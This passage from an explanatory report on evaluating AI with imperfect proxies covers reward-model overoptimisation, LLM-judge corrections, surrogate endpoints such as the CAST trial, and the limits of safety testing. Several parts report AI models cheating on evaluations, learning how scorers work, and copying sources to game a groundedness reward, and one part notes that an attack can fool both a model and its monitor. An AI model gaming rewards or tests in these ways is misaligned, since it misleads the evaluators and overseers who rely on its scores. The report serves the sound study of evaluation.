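The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't solve. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon.

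METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

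A high score is harder to interpret in these cases than in the earlier examples. An exploit that occurs in one answer in 1,000 does little harm if the developer generates only ten answers, but a model that searches for exploits may produce one in a single attempt.

### Proxies that survive moderate optimisation

Developers routinely use imperfect proxies as training rewards, and the models often improve. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised a combined score for grounded answers by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 for others. Pham and colleagues' model learned to copy on one of the paper's three question sets. The combined score covers more than support, including whether the model declines to answer when it should, which may partly explain why the results differ. But the training was designed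 to raise this score, which is still a proxy, so the gain is weaker evidence than an improvement on a separate measure would be.

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI. A *reward model* predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers train language models to score well on it. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead of people as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

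They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain in the gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The researchers fitted this formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With larger reward models or more training data, the results were better.

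The formula puts the peak at *d* = *α*/2*β* and the return to the starting level at twice that distance. With best-of-*n* sampling, *d* grows very slowly as *n* increases, so a developer has a lot of room for error. If the gold score peaked at 100 answers, the formula predicts that it would not fall below the original model's score until about 5 million. In the exploit example, quality also peaks at around 100 answers, but it falls below the original model's at about 1,500. A proxy with many small faults can be much safer to optimise than one with a single large fault, even if both peak at the same point.

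Gao and colleagues attribute the linear term mainly to regressional failure and the later fall mainly to extremal failure. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. METR's findings suggest that current models can, so these results are weak evidence that the decline would be gradual today. The gold standard was also a model, so the study couldn't detect answers that fool people.

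Later work casts doubt on the KL penalty, a common safeguard. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues that it doesn't prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors have a heavy tail. In Pham and colleagues' own experiment, the penalty limited copying but more than doubled refusals.

Moderate optimisation is safe only if someone can tell when it goes too far. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the gap between what developers want and what they reward. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation.

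The first claim is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow for every system. A developer who can measure the goal during training doesn't need to predict when the proxy will fail, because she can stop when quality starts to fall. Pham and colleagues could have done this by monitoring the match with the stored answers. The argument is stronger for rare and severe harms, where a developer may see no failures in testing and the first one in use could do serious damage.

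## When a proxy is good enough

Evaluators can rarely verify the truth of more than a few hundred answers, so they have to decide whether a proxy is good enough for the rest. They can reasonably rely on one under five conditions, each of which they can test.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The evaluator has named the use. | Write down which decision depends on the score, and what score would change it. |
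| She has measured the link between proxy and target in the population in question. | Find out which answers are true in a random sample from that population, and calculate the sensitivity and false-pass rate. |
| The link is the same for all the systems she compares. | Calculate both rates separately for each system. |
| She limits or monitors optimisation pressure. | Keep some labelled questions out of training and selection, and check that accuracy on them still rises with the score. |
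| The costlier error is the rarer one. | Count the false passes and wrong rejections in the sample, and estimate what each costs. |

The proxy's purpose determines which of the other conditions matter. An airline that only wants to certify replies from one assistant can ignore the third condition. The fourth is easy to meet if nobody has trained or selected the assistant on the check.

The second condition requires *labels*, which are verdicts on individual answers from someone who has found out the truth. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that evaluators need labels to learn how often a model judge is right and in which direction it errs. A reliability coefficient calculated from the judge's verdicts alone can't replace labels, and it depends partly on which answers the judge scored.

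The 1,000 ordinary questions from the start of the report illustrate the fifth condition. The check passes 120 false answers and rejects 80 true ones. If a false answer costs a passenger €50 at the gate and a rejected true one means five minutes on the phone, the more harmful error is also the more common one, so the airline shouldn't tell passengers to rely on every reply that passes. The check is still better than nothing, because it stops 80 false answers as well as 80 true ones, and the false ones would have done more harm.

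This condition is only a rule of thumb, because a rare error can still do more total damage than a common one. If one false pass does 1,000 times as much damage as one wrong rejection, false passes must be 1,000 times rarer for the total damage to be equal.

### Rejecting without accepting

Some proxies justify rejecting an answer but not accepting one. If every good answer must have a certain property, any answer without it is bad. A hospital can reject a medication record that doesn't parse, but a record that parses may still contain the wrong dose.

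A check for a necessary property has a sensitivity of 100%, because every good answer has the property, but its false-pass rate can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model produces 1,000 legal citations, and half of them support the claims they accompany. All 500 good citations refer to real cases, but so do 450 of the bad ones. Checking whether each case exists rejects only 50 citations, all bad. Of the 950 that pass, 53% are good, up from 50% before the check.

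When a proxy is sufficient for a property, passing the check establishes the property, but failing it doesn't rule the property out. If a program verifies a formal proof of a theorem, the theorem follows from the axioms. If the program rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, because the proof may just have a gap. Even after a pass, somebody has to read the formal statement to check that it matches what the mathematician meant.

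Groundedness is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, so a lack of support in the source is usually only a reason to check a claim further. In a summary of a contract, however, it is reason enough to delete the claim.

An evaluator should also check that a supposedly necessary property is in fact necessary. For example, many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject patches that work, so a patch can be correct without passing its project's tests.

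### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Showing that a drug for high blood pressure prevents deaths may take years and thousands of patients, but researchers can measure its effect on blood pressure much sooner. Blood pressure is then a *surrogate endpoint*, a measure used in place of an outcome such as death. For a surrogate to be valid, a treatment's effect on it must predict the treatment's effect on the outcome. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, call it a common misunderstanding that a strong association with the outcome is enough.

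In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first practical criterion. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment should tell her nothing more about the outcome. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome, this means

$$P(Y\mid S,T)=P(Y\mid S)$$

For example, patients on a new drug and patients on an old drug must have the same risk of death if they have the same blood pressure. If the new drug also damages the liver, its patients will die more often at the same blood pressure, and the condition fails.

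When the condition holds and the surrogate is either good or bad, the effect on the outcome is easy to predict. Suppose 5% of patients with good blood pressure die, compared with 15% of those with bad blood pressure. A drug that moves 20% of patients from bad to good blood pressure then lowers mortality by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points.

### The CAST trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, the heart often produces extra beats. According to the standard account in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, these can develop into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

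The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives its first results. The investigators gave 2,309 heart attack survivors one or more of the drugs to see whether their extra beats decreased. The extra beats decreased in 1,727 patients (75%), and only those patients went on to the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. So the drugs had already worked on the surrogate in every patient in the main trial. The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

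| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped using both drugs in the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final analysis, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the trial continued with moricizine, in patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. The investigators stopped that part early too, after deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

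The trial showed that Prentice's condition fails for these drugs, without refuting the association between extra beats and death. If the number of extra beats had captured the drugs' full effect on the risk of death, patients with fewer of them would have died less often, whether or not they took a drug. Instead, the drugs raised the risk of death in some other way, and that outweighed any benefit from suppressing the extra beats.

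Doctors can also apply evidence against a surrogate too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that they have extended the CAST result to heart conditions that the trial didn't study. The second condition therefore applies to evidence against a proxy as well as evidence for it. For example, a check that fails on legal questions may work well on restaurant menus.

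### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can harm patients even if it acts only through the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps on average. Yin and colleagues call this the *surrogate paradox* and illustrate it with invented figures, taken from earlier work, for a heart drug and two types of patient.

| | Type 1 (30% of patients) | Type 2 (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% |
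| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival with a regular heartbeat | 98% | 99% |
| Survival with an irregular heartbeat | 0% | 98% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat from 31% to 93%, but it lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%. This happens even though survival would be 99% if every patient had a regular heartbeat and 69% if none did. The drug mostly corrects the heartbeats of type 2 patients, nearly all of whom survive anyway, and it disrupts the heartbeats of some type 1 patients, who can't survive without a regular one.

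Checking Prentice's condition would reveal the problem. Of the patients with irregular heartbeats, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% survive with it. But to calculate the 10% figure, researchers have to follow treated patients until some of them die, which they were using a surrogate to avoid.

Yin and colleagues therefore offer a test that needs outcomes only from patients on the old treatment. The test rules out harm only if the surrogate's average effect on the outcome exceeds a threshold, which researchers can calculate from those patients' results and the surrogate values of patients on the new treatment. In the example, the effect is 30 percentage points and the threshold is about 37, so the test correctly fails to rule out harm. In its basic form, the test assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

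These criteria concern averages, so a treatment that meets them may still harm some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which Prentice's condition holds exactly across the population, but the treatment improves the surrogate for some patients while worsening their outcomes. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites later work that bounds how many such patients there can be.

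### A model that is more grounded and less often right

Suppose a developer replaces the model in a search assistant and tests 1,000 answers from each version. The new model is the treatment, groundedness is the surrogate, and truth is the outcome.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded answers | 700 | 900 |
| Grounded answers that are true | 630 (90%) | 720 (80%) |
| Ungrounded answers | 300 | 100 |
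| Ungrounded answers that are true | 150 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| All true answers | 780 (78%) | 750 (75%) |

The new model's answers are grounded 20 percentage points more often than the old model's but true three points less often. Groundedness still looks like a good sign within each model, because grounded answers are true much more often than ungrounded ones. The drop in accuracy could happen if the old model answered from memory when a page looked out of date, while the new one repeats whatever the page says.

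Prentice's condition fails here because a grounded answer from the new model is less likely to be true than one from the old model. A developer who assumed it held would have applied the old model's rates of 90% and 50% to the new model's answers and predicted that 860 of them, or 86%, were true, which is 11 points too high.

The developer can test the condition by labelling some grounded and some ungrounded answers from each model. But those labels also give her an estimate of how often the new model is right, so using the surrogate saves little work in a single comparison. It becomes useful when it has a track record. Medical researchers usually validate a surrogate by combining many trials that measured both it and the outcome. She could do the same with her last ten model updates, to see whether the updates that raised groundedness most also raised accuracy most. If they did, she has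 some reason to trust groundedness for an eleventh update of the same kind. She has much less reason to trust it for an update that changes how the model searches, or for the first model she trains on the groundedness score itself.

### Correcting a score

An evaluator who knows a check's error rates can work back from the pass rate to the share of true answers. If *s* is the sensitivity and *f* the false-pass rate, then

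$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed pass rate}-f}{s-f}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the check in the 1,000-answer example, the observed pass rate is 0.84, *f* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.9, so the true rate is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. On the contested questions, the pass rate is 0.69 with the same *f* and *s*, so the true rate is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30. Both results are correct.

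Dividing by 0.3 turns each percentage point of error in the observed rate into 3.3 points in the corrected one. Errors in *s* and *f* matter too. If the evaluator puts the sensitivity at 87% when it is really 90%, she gets a corrected rate of 89% instead of 80%.

Suppose she labels 300 randomly chosen answers, finds that 240 are true, and estimates both error rates from them. The corrected rate then has a standard error of about 0.067, however many other answers she runs through the check. The share of true answers among the 300 has a standard error of only 0.023, so she would do better to report that share and ignore the check.

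The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluator can reuse error rates from a larger study, or when the check is much better than this one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in the judge's estimated error rates. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-pass rate that passes 30% of a very large test set, they find that about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. They also show that the correction still works when the share of true answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't.

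Reusing one model's error rates for another saves labelling, but it relies on the third condition. In the example at the start of the report, 80% of assistant A's answers and 70% of assistant B's are true, but B's style gets a larger share of its false answers past the check. As a result, A passes 84% of the time and B 87%. If the evaluator corrects both pass rates with A's error rates, she gets 80% for A and 90% for B. The correction widens B's lead from three points to ten, even though A's answers are more often true.

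Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% confidence interval |
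|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the shared correction was worse than using no correction, and its confidence interval did not reveal the problem. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model would have given a warning, because the gap between sensitivity and false-pass rate was 38 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 on Gemma's.

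This warning doesn't always appear. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly level, the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Fiedler concludes that a small difference in judge quality is necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates, especially when the models are close. His base models are small and the judge was bad at biology, so these figures don't show how often comparisons between leading models go wrong.

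Training a model on a check's verdicts also invalidates the correction. When the developer in the example trained her assistant on the checker's verdicts, the false-pass rate and the pass rate both rose to 90%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a true rate of (0.90 − 0.60)/0.30, or 100%, although the assistant is still right only 80% of the time. The new error rates make the denominator zero, so no correction is possible.

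### Combining a check with a labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a large number of cheap scores with a small number of labels. It has four steps:

1. Run the check on all the answers and calculate the pass rate.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers and find out which are true.
3. For each answer in the sample, subtract the check's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) from the label (1 for true, 0 for false), and average these differences.
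4. Add the average difference to the pass rate.

Suppose an airline has 100,000 replies, and 84% pass the proxy check. In a random sample of 300, 240 are true and 252 pass, so the share that is true is 4 percentage points lower than the share that passes (12/300). Subtracting 4 points from 84% gives an estimate that 80% of all the replies are true.

The method doesn't require the check to be accurate, because the sample measures its average error. But it helps only if the check agrees with the labels often enough. If *d* is the share of answers on which the two disagree, *b* the average difference and *m* the number of labels, the standard error is close to

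$$\sqrt{\frac{d-b^2}{m}}$$

when the check has scored many more answers than anyone has labelled. This follows from a formula in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

| What the evaluator uses | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 300 labels alone | 0.023 |
| 300 labels and the airline's check, which disagrees with them on 20% of answers | 0.026 |
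| 300 labels and a check without bias that disagrees with them on 5% | 0.013 |

The airline's check makes the estimate slightly worse. The better check improves it about as much as tripling the number of labels to roughly 950 would.

When the true rate is 80%, an unbiased check helps only if it disagrees with the labels on fewer than 16% of answers (0.8 × 0.2). When the true rate is 95%, the limit falls to just under 5%. So as an assistant improves, a check must also improve to remain useful.

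Tuned versions of the method give the check less weight when it is less informative. The best weight for the airline's check is about 0.36, which lowers the standard error to 0.022. Adding about 36 labels would have the same effect, so the check is no longer harmful but is still nearly useless. Chen and colleagues prove that for true-or-false verdicts and large samples, the tuned version extracts as much information as any method can without further assumptions.

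*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the labels. Using a judge with a value of 0.4 is about as useful as having one and a half times as many labels, while a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. The airline's check scores 0.11, and the check that disagrees on only 5% of answers scores 0.71.

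His simulations also show that a judge can agree closely with human raters and still need a correction. He compared groups with no real difference between them, where a sound test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. One judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, usually called almost perfect agreement, but tests on its raw scores found a significant difference about 37% of the time. On rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90. If a judge slightly favours one group, making its scores less noisy raises agreement but also makes the false difference easier to detect.

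The labelled answers have to be a random sample from the population being measured. If the airline applied the −0.04 correction from its ordinary questions to the 69% pass rate on contested ones, it would get 65%, although only 30% of those answers are true. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt on the same answers later used to correct its scores, because the judge will then look better on them than it is elsewhere. He recommends at least 30 labels for each system or condition.

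Researchers have begun to apply the method outside simulations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. The paper reports tests on a public benchmark and in a live comparison of two versions of a product. The method can still mislead when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology example, the tuned version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its 95% interval missed the true value.

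Like the score correction, this method estimates a rate and can't certify an individual answer.

### The labels are proxies too

A sceptic might object that labels are proxies for truth too. A label records what somebody concluded, and that person may have been tired, misinformed or impressed by good writing. If every measurement relies on a proxy, it seems arbitrary to criticise groundedness for being one.

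*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) provides evidence for the first part of this objection. It examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate model judges. A simple program that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A judge could therefore match many of those votes without understanding either answer. Some of the votes may have rewarded length or layout, but the result doesn't establish that the voters ignored content, because good answers may also tend to look different from bad ones.

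Benchmarks have the same difficulty. In other fields, researchers validate a new test by comparing it with one they already trust. Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so a new benchmark can only be compared with others that may be invalid themselves.

But it doesn't follow that all proxies are equally good. A grocer's scale measures weight by how far a spring stretches. An inspector can test it with a reference weight, and her office can test that weight against a better one. Each step is imperfect, but each is more reliable than the one before and can reveal its errors. For the airline, the chain might look like this:

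| Check | Error that the next check can reveal |
|---|---|
| A program compares the reply with the baggage page. | The program misreads the page. |
| An employee compares the reply with the page. | The page is out of date. |
| An employee compares the reply with the rules that gate staff have to follow. | Gate staff apply a different limit in practice. |
| The airline looks at what passengers with such bags actually paid. | A few payments were mistakes. |

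An evaluator doesn't have to complete the chain for every reply. She can run the program on all of them, compare a few hundred with the current rules, and look up the payments for a few dozen.

Another check adds little if it shares the errors of the previous one. An employee who labels replies by reading the outdated page will agree with the program's mistake. Two model judges can also share errors.

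CAST revealed the error because the investigators counted deaths rather than stopping at extra beats. If they had only counted the beats more precisely, or had more cardiologists read the recordings, the drugs would have looked even better. Deaths are much closer to what the drugs were for, though patients also care about whether a drug makes their lives miserable.

The sceptic is right that an evaluator should say where her chain ends. "Accurate according to two employees who checked the current rules" is more useful than "accurate". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* similarly asks researchers to state how they obtained each label, because readers can't work this out afterwards.

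### When no better check exists

For some harms, every proxy in the chain is far from the target. Suppose a developer wants to know how often her model would help someone cause a catastrophe, such as a deadly epidemic. She can't observe that outcome in a trial, and she can't wait for it to happen in ordinary use, because the evaluation is meant to help prevent it.

She can't make up for this with a larger test set. To establish with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, she needs about three million independent tests without a failure. Even if the true rate is one in two million, a system used a billion times a year would fail about 500 times a year. The tests would also have to resemble future use, including attempts by attackers who change their methods after reading about the tests. When errors are heavy-tailed, an ordinary sample may contain none of the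 failures that matter most.

Engineers often estimate how rarely a system fails from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two safeguards fails once in 1,000 attacks, which is easy enough to measure, and they fail independently, both should fail together once in a million. But if an attack that defeats the first safeguard defeats the second 10% of the time, both fail once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. We should expect some dependence between model safeguards, since a prompt that misleads a model may well mislead a monitor built from a similar one. The developer can measure part of this dependence by testing the second safeguard on attacks that got past the first, but only on attacks that somebody has already thought of.

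Yu and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks document which risks they leave out. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed do so. This documentation helps readers avoid treating a pass as evidence about risks the benchmark didn't test.

A proxy can justify withholding a model that helps with a simulated attack, even though the developer can't say how likely a real attack is. A proxy can also help to justify release if a model can't answer even basic questions about growing a virus. Once a model can answer them, the developer loses this argument and has to rely on refusals and other safeguards. A perfect record in tests of those safeguards is much weaker evidence of safety than the model's earlier inability to answer.
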